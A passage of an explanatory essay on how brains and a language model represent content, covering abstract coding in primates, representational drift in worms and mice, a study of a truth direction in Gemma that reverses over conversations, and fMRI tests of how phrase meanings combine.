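Bernardi and colleagues applied the tests to two monkeys that held down a button and looked at one of four pictures. The monkey had to let go for two of the pictures and keep holding for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the pictures and only avoided a delay for the others. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards for all four pictures changed without any signal, and later they changed back. Each arrangement was a context. After getting the first picture wrong, the monkeys did better than chance on pictures they hadn't yet seen since the change, so they must have inferred that the correct responses to those pictures had changed too.

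Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. One split separates the contexts, another separates reward from no reward, and a third separates the two actions. Most of the others have no particular meaning. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and ordinary decoders could recover nearly all 35 splits from each area. Far fewer splits passed the tests for a stable direction. Just before a picture appeared, context and the reward on the previous trial passed in all three areas. The previous action passed in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could recover it there.

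After the picture appeared, context lost its stable direction in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the prefrontal areas. An ordinary decoder still identified the context there about 90 per cent of the time, but a decoder trained on some conditions performed at chance on the others, as in code Q. At this stage the monkey has to combine the context with the picture to choose an action. The coming action and the expected reward did have stable directions then, so the area may have been carrying the result of combining context and picture in a more reusable form than the context itself. Context kept a more stable direction in the hippocampus.

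The evidence that these directions matter for behaviour is suggestive but weak. Cross-condition decoding of context was 7 to 11 percentage points less accurate before errors than before correct responses. Ordinary decoding was also 5 to 7 points less accurate before errors. That drop wasn't significant, but the estimates were much noisier. The results therefore don't show that the errors had more to do with the arrangement of the patterns than with a loss of information.

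In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) did a similar analysis of neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of patients doing a task that also involved inference. Only the hippocampus had directions that generalized in this way, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. These directions seem to have formed as the patients came to understand the task, whereas a patient's cells for Jackie Chan may have had years to become stable.

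### One colour code for two tasks

The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study did one task with two sets of answers. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained two monkeys on three tasks that shared components. The monkeys saw an object that varied in shape and colour, and answered by looking at one of four targets.

| Task | What the monkey judges | Targets |
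|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1. The researchers recorded from five brain regions, including 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. A decoder trained there to tell red from green during C2 also worked during C1, and one trained during C1 worked during C2. A decoder for response direction also transferred between S1 and C1.

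The colour result could also be explained by eye movements. The target for red was on the right in both C1 and C2, and the target for green was on the left, so a decoder of eye-movement direction would transfer too. Tafazoli and colleagues report further analyses that control for movement. The timing also favours colour, because the decoder trained on C2 worked on C1 from 65 milliseconds after the object appeared, while information about the response emerged only after more than 100 milliseconds.

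The colour code was less general in other regions. It transferred between the two colour tasks more weakly and later in three of them, and did not transfer significantly in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, although an ordinary decoder could recover colour there. The response code transferred in all five regions. So whether "red" has a stable code depends on the brain region, even when the monkey and the task are the same.

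In the experiment, the same colour signal also seemed to combine with different response signals depending on the task. During C1, the strength of the colour signal on a trial predicted only the later signal for the upper-left or lower-right response. During C2, it predicted the signal for the upper-right or lower-left response instead. But the researchers didn't alter the colour signal to see whether the response changed, so a common cause could explain the correlation.

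### What learning does to the parts

These monkeys had already learned their tasks when the recordings began, whereas Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded two monkeys from the first session onwards. The monkeys kept their eyes on a screen while a colour appeared, followed by a shape. Blue followed by a square led to a reward, as did green followed by a diamond, but the other two combinations didn't. Neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward, just as neither s nor c alone predicts r. As the monkeys learned the rule, they became more likely to look away early on trials that would end without a reward.

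At first, decoders could recover the colour, the shape and the rewarded combinations from the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the preferences of the 376 recorded neurons looked like a random mixture of all three. By the last quarter of training, decoding had become worse for colour and shape but hadn't changed for the rewarded combinations. More of the neurons' preferences now concerned whether the combination was rewarded. The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so they observed this change across the population rather than by following individual neurons over time.

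With practice, the monkeys' prefrontal cortex seems to have kept representing the answer, while much of the colour and shape information used to reach it faded. Colour and shape were no longer prominent there at the time when the answer was, though the monkeys' brains must still have registered them somewhere, perhaps in visual areas. One might have expected practice to make the codes for colour and shape cleaner and more separate instead.

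The researchers then introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, and the responses to the old and new sets became aligned. A single direction seems to represent the rule, regardless of the stimuli. But combinations that satisfied the rule also predicted a reward, so the direction may have represented the expectation of a reward rather than any relation between colour and shape. Wójcik and colleagues report that their results also hold in an older experiment in which monkeys compared a stimulus with a sample.

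### Self and prey

In "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the same parts swap roles. None of these experiments involves anything like that, but Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients playing a video game in which they steered a circle to catch fleeing squares, often with two to choose from. The same location could therefore belong to the player, to the prey the player went on to catch, or to the other prey.

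About 30 per cent of the neurons tracked the player's position, 26 per cent the chosen prey's and 19 per cent the unchosen prey's, and many neurons tracked more than one. A different combination of neurons carried each position. The ten main patterns in the neurons' maps of the player's position accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in those maps, but only 12 per cent in the maps for the chosen prey and 10 per cent in those for the unchosen prey. The maps were still related, since a simple linear rule could partly predict one from another.

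They then trained a decoder to tell whether the player was on the left or the right of the screen. It was correct 73 per cent of the time when applied to activity for the chosen prey, but only 32 per cent of the time for the unchosen prey. This is well below the chance level of 50 per cent, so the decoder usually mistook left for right and right for left. Smolensky's tensor product allows for both results, because a decoder trained on one role works on another if the role vectors overlap positively, performs at chance if they are at right angles, and gives reversed answers if they overlap negatively.

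Chericoni and colleagues count the reversal as generalization because the relation is consistent. A later stage could use that relation, but only if it also had information about which prey the player was chasing. Otherwise, applying the same rule to every role would give the wrong side for the unchosen prey about two times in three. So the direction does not have the fixed meaning "on the left" for every role in the game.

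The reversal might also reflect the player's own position. A player chasing one prey may tend to move away from the other, so the player and the unchosen prey may often have been on opposite sides of the screen. A signal for the player's position alone would then look like a reversed signal for the position of the unchosen prey. The researchers jointly fitted the effects of all the positions on each neuron's firing, which makes this less likely but may not rule it out.

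### Whether these are the parts the classical view needs

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) draw a strong conclusion from such findings. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, they cite Bernardi and colleagues and Courellis and colleagues, and write that the geometry of neural representations "provides an existence proof" that biological intelligence generalizes by recombining structured primitives. By primitives they mean minimal units that can be reused across contexts.

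Cross-condition decoding can find a stable direction, which would be useful for dealing with a new combination, but it doesn't show that the animal can deal with one. The held-out conditions are new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had seen every picture in both contexts many times. Wisniewski similarly says that successful transfer is necessary but not sufficient for compositional coding. A brain that stored the correct response to each of the eight conditions separately could still have a stable direction for context.

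A better test would use a combination that the animal had never tried. Tafazoli and colleagues' three tasks leave out one combination, judging shape and answering with the upper-right and lower-left targets. It would be much stronger evidence for reusable parts if the monkeys could do this as soon as they knew what the task was, and if activity for shape led to activity for those targets as activity for colour did in C2. Samborska and colleagues' mice faced new arrangements of ports. Early in training they took many reversals to learn the new sequence of pokes, but by the end they learned it within one. This is real transfer, but the mice needed a series of problems to become good at it, and the researchers recorded their neurons only after the improvement had levelled off.

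Training influences which stable directions exist. Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network to look at handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. A decoder could recover every split from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report had stable directions. Training on a different pair of questions would presumably have produced different parts from the same digits.

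*Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports similar evidence from rats that first learned to respond according to whether two odours matched, and then learned a new rule based on an odour's identity. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex still separated matches from non-matches after the rule changed, but not in rats that had learned only the second rule. Training doesn't determine everything, though, because *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* found that the arrangement of prefrontal activity can reflect different strategies in animals that perform a task equally well.

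The parts that come from training are stable over a narrower range than Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument for the classical view requires. In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, the direction for context was stable before a picture appeared, but in one area it was not stable afterwards. In Tafazoli and colleagues' experiment, the colour code was shared between tasks in one region and largely specific to each task in others. In Chericoni and colleagues' experiment, the code for left and right reversed with the role. That the parts are learned is not by itself an objection to the classical view, since people learn words too and the argument depends on what parts do once a mind has them. The prior rule in the rats even shows that a learned distinction can outlast the task that required it.

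The tasks also make stable directions more likely. Experimenters vary colour independently of shape, and context independently of reward, so that they can tell which one a neuron is responding to. An animal in such a task benefits from representing the variables separately. Outside the laboratory, variables are rarely so independent. The colour, softness, smell and sweetness of fruit mostly change together, so one direction for ripeness might serve a monkey better than four separate ones. An experimenter who trained the monkey to sort fruit by colour alone might then find a stable direction for colour that the training had created.

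## Whether internal state and time change what activity means

A monkey's coding direction for colour might stay the same across tasks but change when the monkey is hungry, or after a month. Researchers can check this by fitting a decoder at one time and applying it, unchanged, at another. If the decoder fails, it may again be because the same thing now produces new patterns of activity or because the old patterns now stand for something else.

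Suppose two neurons respond to the smells of cherry and mint, and a decoder fitted on day 1 outputs cherry whenever the first neuron fires faster than the second. Each pair of numbers gives the two firing rates, and the last two columns show two ways the code might have changed after a month.

| Smell | Day 1 | New patterns | Exchanged patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | (6, 2) | (8, 9) | (2, 6) |
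| Mint | (2, 6) | (3, 4) | (6, 2) |

With the new patterns, the old decoder outputs mint both times and is right half the time. But the rule "cherry if the first neuron's rate is above 5" works on both days, so the activity isn't ambiguous. With the exchanged patterns, the old decoder is always wrong, and no rule that ignores the date can be right on both days.

Accuracy at chance therefore suggests new patterns, and accuracy below chance suggests that patterns have exchanged meanings, but neither is proof. If cherry had moved to (1, 9) and mint to (9, 1), the old decoder would also be wrong every time, even though neither pattern occurred on day 1. A position along the decoder's direction would have changed meaning, but no whole pattern would have.

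### A worm before and after a shock

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of about 143 neurons at a time in the heads of 14 worms. Each worm explored sparse food for 16 minutes while a microscope followed it and measured a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

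Instead of decoding behaviour from activity, the researchers fitted an encoding model, which predicts each neuron's activity from behaviour:

n(t) = b + D(c₁v + c₂h + c₃p)/(s + 1) + s(n(t − 1) − b)/(s + 1).

Here v, h and p are the worm's velocity, the bend of its head and its feeding rate at time t, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the neuron's weights for these behaviours. The neuron's baseline activity is b, and s determines how long past behaviour affects the neuron's activity. D has one value when the worm moves forwards and another when it reverses. About 59 per cent of the neurons had a reliable relation to at least one of the three behaviours. When the researchers paired one worm's neurons with another worm's behaviour, the figure was under 3 per cent.

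For some neurons, D changes sign. RMDD neurons are more active when the worm's head bends towards its back during forward movement, but during reversing they are more active when it bends towards the belly. Like the unit r, these neurons are ambiguous on their own. A downstream neuron could distinguish the two bends if it also received a signal for the direction of movement, which many of the worm's neurons carry.

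Other changes were slower. Atanas and colleagues fitted one model to the first half of each recording and another to the second half. They found that the relation between activity and behaviour had changed in about 31 per cent of the neurons related to behaviour. The figure was 24 per cent in a second strain of worm, in which researchers can identify each neuron by its colour and position.

A neuron can change its relation to behaviour without changing what it signals. If c₃ falls from 2 to 1, the neuron responds half as strongly to feeding, but a decoder could still correctly identify feeding from high activity. The 31 per cent includes worm neurons that switched from one behaviour to another, those that gained or lost a relation altogether, and those that changed only subtly, so fewer than 31 per cent came to signal a different behaviour.

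To change the worms' state deliberately, the researchers made 30 more recordings in which they heated the ground around the worm's head by 10°C for one second. The heat was gone within three seconds, but the worms reversed more and ate less for minutes afterwards. Among neurons whose activity was related to behaviour, 35 per cent changed that relation at the time of the shock, compared with 24 per cent in worms that received no shock. The shock therefore had an effect, but many neurons changed without a shock. Some of those changes may also reflect the worm's state, because more neurons changed when the worm's behaviour changed more.

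Feeding provides the clearest example. Before the shock, four types of neuron, MC, M3, M4 and AIN, were active in bursts that coincided with feeding. Afterwards the bursts continued, but the worm didn't feed. A decoder fitted to these neurons before the shock would have wrongly predicted feeding after it.

The same pattern may have acquired a new meaning, or its meaning may have stayed the same while other neurons blocked its effect. Silencing MC and M4 reduces feeding, so these neurons help to cause it, and their bursts may be a command to feed. Two other types, MI and M1, are most active during pauses in feeding, and the shock raised their activity for the rest of the recording. Atanas and colleagues suggest that MI and M1 may block the feeding that the other four types would normally produce. If so, the bursts were still a command to feed after the shock, but the command was blocked. If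 the bursts instead represent what the worm is doing, they meant "feeding" before the shock but not after it. The recordings fit both descriptions. In either case, the activity of all six types together might still indicate whether the worm is feeding.

An animal's state can matter more than several weeks of elapsed time. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* describes recordings from 126 cells in the first part of the brain to process smells, in four mice both awake and under anaesthetic. When the researchers applied a decoder four weeks after fitting it, its accuracy at identifying odours fell from 52 to 33 per cent in awake mice and from 56 to 37 per cent in anaesthetised ones, still well above chance. A decoder fitted in one state and applied in the other on the same day was less accurate than one applied in the same state four weeks later.

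### Parietal cortex over a month

In representational drift, the neurons that respond to something change gradually over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, studied it in five mice that had learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The mice had to turn left if the walls at the start were white and right if they were black. Before the turn, they ran through a stretch where the walls looked the same on every trial. The researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to link what an animal sees with what it does, almost every day for about a month.

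On any one day, about 29 per cent of the active neurons distinguished white trials from black ones, but only about 2 per cent of neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron with a clear relation to the mouse's behaviour or position was more likely to have lost or changed that relation than kept it. A decoder fitted to one day's activity became less accurate as the days passed but stayed above chance over the intervals tested, and it did better when it used more neurons.

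The decoder kept working because neurons usually gained or lost a preference without reversing it. Only 4.7 per cent switched from preferring one kind of trial to preferring the other, compared with the 45 to 50 per cent expected from random reshuffling. Suppose a decoder adds up evidence from 100 neurons, and on day 1 each contributes 1 towards the right answer. Weeks later, 45 still contribute 1, 50 have lost their preference and contribute 0, and 5 have switched and contribute −1. The total has fallen from 100 to 40, which still favours the right answer, although noise will cause more errors. Neurons that have gained a preference since day 1 don't help, because the decoder gives them no weight.

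Drift in this area therefore mostly means that the same content comes to be represented by a new pattern of activity. Driscoll and colleagues describe much of the change as lying at right angles to the direction that separates the two kinds of trial, so it has little effect on a decoder that uses this direction. They point out that this doesn't require a special mechanism. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so even random changes will mostly have little effect along it.

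Single neurons are less stable. Two of the mice later learned to respond to additional patterns on the walls. The neurons that responded to a new pattern were more likely than a random sample to have responded to the white or black walls within the previous ten days. A single neuron's firing is therefore unlikely to have a fixed meaning, even if the population can still be decoded.

### Smells that lose their patterns

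Drift was greater in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area that receives signals about smell. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) reports on 379 neurons in six mice, followed for 32 days. Every eight days the researchers presented four or eight odours, seven times each. A decoder fitted on the first day identified the odours at close to chance by the last. Using only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, accuracy fell from 74 to 33 per cent, with chance at 25 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the neurons kept stable responses to the odours.

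A new decoder fitted on any given day could still tell the odours apart, although slightly less well towards the end. The activity therefore carried information about the odours throughout, and most of the old decoder's loss of accuracy came from the change in patterns. Its accuracy fell close to chance, whereas it would have been wrong on nearly every trial if the odours had exchanged patterns. The angle between an odour's old and new patterns grew by about 1.3 degrees a day and seemed to be approaching 90 degrees, the angle expected between unrelated patterns. This suggests that the odours acquired new patterns rather than one another's old ones, although four or eight odours are too few to establish that an old pattern never comes to represent another odour.

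The drift also didn't depend much on whether an odour mattered to the mouse. After Schoonover and colleagues paired an odour with a foot shock, mice kept trying to escape from the odour for the rest of the experiment, yet its pattern drifted about as fast as the patterns for neutral odours. Daily exposure did slow the drift, to about 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, the patterns for those familiar odours drifted as fast as the rest.

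There is weaker evidence of something similar in people. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* reports that a decoder identifying tastes from activity in the insula, a region deep in the folds of the cortex, did worse across days than within a day. The drop was barely significant for tastes and not significant for odours.

### How behaviour could survive drift

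If the mice's brains rely on these patterns, something has to compensate for the changes. In parietal cortex, a direction in neural activity that drift mostly leaves unchanged may be enough to distinguish left from right choices, but Driscoll and colleagues think a later stage of processing would have to adjust to do much better than chance over long periods. In piriform cortex, almost no information that a fixed decoder could use remained after a month.

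The task would be easier if drift preserved the distances between patterns, as the rotation of the two-neuron code for tones did. If the code could only rotate and shift, without being reflected, a later stage would need the new patterns for only two of the tones. It could calculate the new patterns for the two loud tones from those for the two quiet ones, without the loud tones being played again.

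In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) report drift of about this kind. They recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex as six mice moved around a figure-8 maze, in sessions spread over 47 days. The correlation between the population's responses to the same place fell from about 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for those furthest apart. But the changes were consistent with a rotation that preserved the relations between the patterns for different places. The four regions also drifted at similar rates, and when one changed more than usual between sessions, the others tended to as well.

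This supports Churchland's view of meaning as position, as grid cells do. But Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between odour patterns also drifted across test days, until they were nearly as different as if the odours' labels had been shuffled. The difference might lie in what the patterns represent. A mouse always passes through neighbouring places in a maze in order, which could help preserve the relations between their patterns. The odours were chosen to be dissimilar, so there was less structure to preserve. Schaffer (2023) nevertheless defends the general claim in the title of *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, using piriform cortex as the main example.

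A later stage could also follow the drift by adjusting a little at a time. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, argue that this is easier if a few neurons change abruptly than if they all change slightly. Suppose ten neurons usually give the same signal about whether the walls were white. If one suddenly differs from the other nine, a later stage can identify it and adjust its weight, but if all ten shift a little, none stands out. Micou and O'Leary found that drift in parietal and visual cortex didn't fit a standard model in which changes build up through many small random steps.

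Whether drift preserves content depends partly on these later stages. By Pohl and colleagues' definition, an odour's new pattern has the old content if later stages have learned to read it as that odour. If they haven't, the new pattern may have no content, or it may have the wrong content, so that the brain misrepresents the smell. A scientist can't distinguish these cases with a decoder fitted before the drift, because it fails in both.

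Stable behaviour is some evidence that later stages adjust to drift, but only if the behaviour depends on the area that drifts. It probably does in Driscoll and colleagues' maze, because suppressing activity around the parietal area reduced accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had mastered the task. The effects may have spread beyond that area, though. In the smell experiment, the mice could have recognised the dangerous odour by another route. Schoonover and colleagues point out that the olfactory bulb, where earlier work found stable responses over months, sends signals to several other areas, and they suggest that piriform cortex may not be what identifies an odour. They also raise the possibility that piriform cortex learns quickly and passes what it learns to a more stable area.

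*Wider Than the Sky* treats this instability as evidence that smell uses a flexible strategy suited to unpredictable surroundings, rather than a map of the world. It is reasonable to conclude that there is no permanent map, but the odours had distinct patterns on every day of the experiment, so piriform cortex may still represent them.

### Whether the animal changed instead

An animal that behaves slightly differently each week also receives slightly different input, whereas the explanations above all assume that the brain's response to the same input changed. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked at pictures in six sessions over about three weeks. Where a person looked in the same picture differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts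 of each picture that the person hadn't looked at and gave the result to an artificial network modelled on the visual system. The network's activity for the same picture drifted even though its connections stayed fixed.

Yuan and colleagues did not record from brains, so their experiment shows only that changes in gaze could produce drift. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes earlier work in which the responses of mouse visual cortex to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. Changes in gaze might explain this difference, because a film gives the animal more places to look than a uniform pattern of stripes does.

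Gaze can't easily explain every case of drift. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons' preferred angles also drift over several days. Excluding the half of the changes that running and arousal could have affected most made little difference to this result. These two findings about visual cortex may conflict less than they seem, because researchers measure drift in different ways. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists four measures, including changes in a single neuron's preference and the failure of a fixed decoder. A population can be stable by one measure while its neurons drift by another. Mace's complaint that neuroscience has no agreed measure of when two patterns are the same applies here too.

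The studies of drift have tried to exclude changes in behaviour. Driscoll and colleagues found that activity differed much more between distant days than between trials with the least similar behaviour. Peters and colleagues removed the part of the drift associated with changes in the mouse's position, speed, acceleration and the forces on its head, and the remaining drift was only slightly slower. But they moved the reward from one side of the maze to the other after the tenth session, so the task changed partway through.

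Schoonover and colleagues argue that changes in arousal can't explain their results, because the responses moved steadily away from where they started instead of varying around an average. This argument rules out states that come and go, but not a habit that changes steadily, as people's gaze did. Mice might, for example, gradually change how they sniff. But responses to familiar odours drifted more slowly than responses to unfamiliar ones in the same neurons and sessions. A general change in sniffing would probably have affected both about equally, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

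### A direction for truth in a language model

Experimenters can control a language model's input exactly. The model's connections stay fixed during a conversation, so if its response to a question changes, the cause must be the text that came before. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation still does so at the end.

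They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters. They prepared yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was correct for half of them, so that a direction for "yes" couldn't be mistaken for a direction for truth. For each question they supplied both answers in turn and recorded the model's activity as it processed the word "yes" or "no". This showed how the model represented each answer, including the one it wouldn't have given itself. They then fitted a decoder that gives each answer a score, φ, which is higher the more factual the answer appears.

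To summarise the results, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum covers all the questions. If "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "no" scores −1 and "yes" scores 2, it subtracts 3. A margin near zero means that the decoder no longer separates true answers from false ones overall, and a negative margin means that it tends to get them the wrong way round.

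Lampinen and colleagues first tried a simple game in which the user announces that it is opposite day, when every answer should be the opposite of the real one, and two examples follow. The margin for questions that the decoder hadn't seen became negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. The researchers suspected that their direction had tracked the appropriate answer, which is normally also the true one.

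They therefore fitted a new direction to the ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together. This is like fitting one decoder to both days in the cherry and mint example. If a single direction can separate true answers from false ones in both settings, the game has changed only what positions along the original direction mean, and truth can still be read from the model's activity as a whole.

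They then tested the new direction on two conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma hadn't produced either conversation, but the researchers presented the model's side as if it had. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of each conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

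| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra result is the better evidence, because the researchers counted "no" as the correct answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), which some people would dispute. The margin also reversed when the researchers had the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

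Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the effect varied with the model. It was somewhat weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters, and a version with 4 billion showed little change. A model from another family, Qwen3 14B, showed the same reversals on opposite day. The researchers couldn't test it on the questions about consciousness because it answered them too poorly at the outset. A different method of finding the direction, which doesn't require the correct answers, also often failed after the conversations, even on general questions.

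### What the direction tracks

These results could mean that the direction changed its content, so that a position that had meant "true" came to mean "false". The change would have to be limited to some questions, though, because the direction still separated true from false correctly for the general questions at the same point in the conversation. The same position would have to mean "true" for questions about sound and "false" for questions about chakras, so its meaning would depend on context in a complicated way.

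The other reading is that the direction always tracks what is true for the role the model is playing. A character who believes in chakras would still know that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so how the model represents the general questions shouldn't change. Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, and the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. When they ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin moved part of the way back. Stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request, including one about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect. This also fits the reading, because a writer doesn't have to believe their own story.

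Lampinen and colleagues think many of their results fit this second reading, which explains more of the results while giving the direction a single content. On this reading, the false answer about chakras moved because it is now true within the role, and the positions still mean what they did before. But the reading would explain nothing if the only evidence of the role were the answers themselves, since any reversal could then count as a change of role. The argument between the two models is better evidence, because the script determines who is speaking. Another test could use a character who believes one thing about chakras and says another. If this reading is right, the direction should follow what the character believes. Opposite day comes close to this, but the researchers used it to fit the direction, so it can't also serve as the test.

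On either reading, a detector of false statements based on this direction would have classified false claims about chakras as true. Lampinen and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of learned directions, also rely on each direction keeping its meaning throughout a text. They think their results support Ekdeep Singh Lubana and co-workers, who argued in 2025 that the main methods of interpreting language models neglect how representations change as a text unfolds.

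The researchers also tried steering, which means adding to the model's activity along a direction, to see how its answers changed. They used a different direction for this, fitted to activity just before the model answers. With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". The same steering made "no" more likely after the conversation about chakras, but still made "yes" more likely after the one about consciousness.

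If content depends on how later stages use a signal, the reversal suggests that this direction's content changed in one of the conversations. But the push may have kept meaning "the true answer is yes" while the model began to answer the other way, as a player does on opposite day. The worm's feeding neurons raise the same problem, because activity can keep its content and still have a new effect if something else in the system changes. There are also no steering results to help choose between the two readings of the factuality direction, because the researchers didn't steer along it.

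## Whether brain responses to phrases are built from word meanings

A pattern of activity that keeps its meaning from day to day can help build thoughts only if it can combine with other patterns. Someone who has never heard the phrase "party boat" can work out that it means a boat for parties. If the brain does this by combining its representations of the two words, scientists should be able to predict its response to the phrase from the words alone. Most attempts use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

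### Predicting a phrase from its words

Researchers usually start with a list of numbers for each word from a program that has learned from large amounts of text. One such program, word2vec, gives similar lists to words that occur in similar settings. The researchers then combine the lists for two words, w₁ and w₂, by a rule. Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, compared three:

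- addition: w₁ + w₂
- multiplication: w₁ ⊙ w₂, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists
- a learned rule: Mw₁ + Hw₂

M and H are grids of numbers that transform each word's list according to its role. In "party boat", M transforms the modifier, "party", and H transforms the main noun, "boat". Both grids are learned from thousands of existing compounds. As in Smolensky's tensor product, a word's contribution depends on its role, so only this rule distinguishes a house dog from a dog house.

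A list of 400 numbers can't be matched to voxels one by one, so the researchers compare distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their networks. If a rule gives two phrases similar lists, the brain's responses to those phrases should be similar too. Here is an example with invented lists of two numbers:

| Phrase | First word | Second word | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party boat | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |
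| Ski jacket | (5, 1) | (0, 4) | (5, 5) | (0, 4) |
| Dog tail | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |

Addition predicts that the response to "party boat" will most resemble the response to "ski jacket", while multiplication predicts that it will most resemble the response to "dog tail".

All three rules are compositional in the formal sense, because each word has one list and the same operation always combines the lists. Comparing the rules can show how meanings combine, but testing whether they combine at all requires an alternative that doesn't build the phrase's meaning from its words. Such an alternative exists for familiar phrases, because the text program can learn a list for the whole phrase as if it were a single word.

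### Two-word phrases in four experiments

Ciapparelli and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 85 participants in total. Three used pairs of nouns and the fourth used adjectives with nouns. The participants judged whether phrases were meaningful, related or familiar, except in one experiment, where they only had to notice when a word reappeared in the same position.

Multiplication fitted the responses of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a frontal region important for language. It narrowly missed the threshold in the left anterior temporal lobe, where the researchers expected it to fit best and where fMRI signals are weak. Addition fitted the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, largely because of the second word. The learned rule fitted none of the four regions tested, although it predicts how people judge and process compounds.

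In the experiment where people only watched for repeated words, multiplication still fitted responses in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Ciapparelli and colleagues conclude that this region combines meanings whether or not the task requires it. Addition no longer fitted responses in the angular gyrus, but the experiment had only 23 participants, which may be too few to detect the effect.

The evidence that the frontal region multiplies meanings is weaker than it first appears. The p-value, which is the probability of a fit at least this good if there were no real relation, was 0.011 for multiplication, 0.016 for the first word alone and 0.023 for addition. Only multiplication was below the threshold of 0.0125. The researchers did not test the rules against each other, so multiplication may not fit better than the first word alone.

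Multiplication also can't capture the whole meaning of a phrase. Two of the experiments included both "ski jacket" and "jacket ski", and multiplying gives both phrases the same list, although only the first makes sense.

The product might partly fit the responses of a region that doesn't combine meanings and responds only to how well two words go together. Adding up the numbers in a product gives the overlap between the two words' lists, which is large when the words are closely related. Two phrases made of closely related words will therefore tend to have similar products, whatever the phrases are about. Earlier studies linked the left inferior frontal gyrus to phrases that are hard to make sense of. Ciapparelli and colleagues think difficulty is an unlikely explanation because the tasks varied, but how closely two words are related doesn't change with the task.

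They also point out that they had no brain responses to the single words, but they describe a 2011 study by Baron and Osherson that measured responses to the parts as well as the combinations. Participants looked at faces while the researchers measured patterns for "male", "female", "adult" and "child", and for combinations such as "woman" and "boy". Multiplying the patterns for the parts predicted the patterns for the combinations in only two regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe. This is a more direct test because it predicts brain activity from other brain activity. But adding the patterns also worked in the left anterior temporal lobe, so the result doesn't settle which operation the region performs.

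### Word meanings with and without a link

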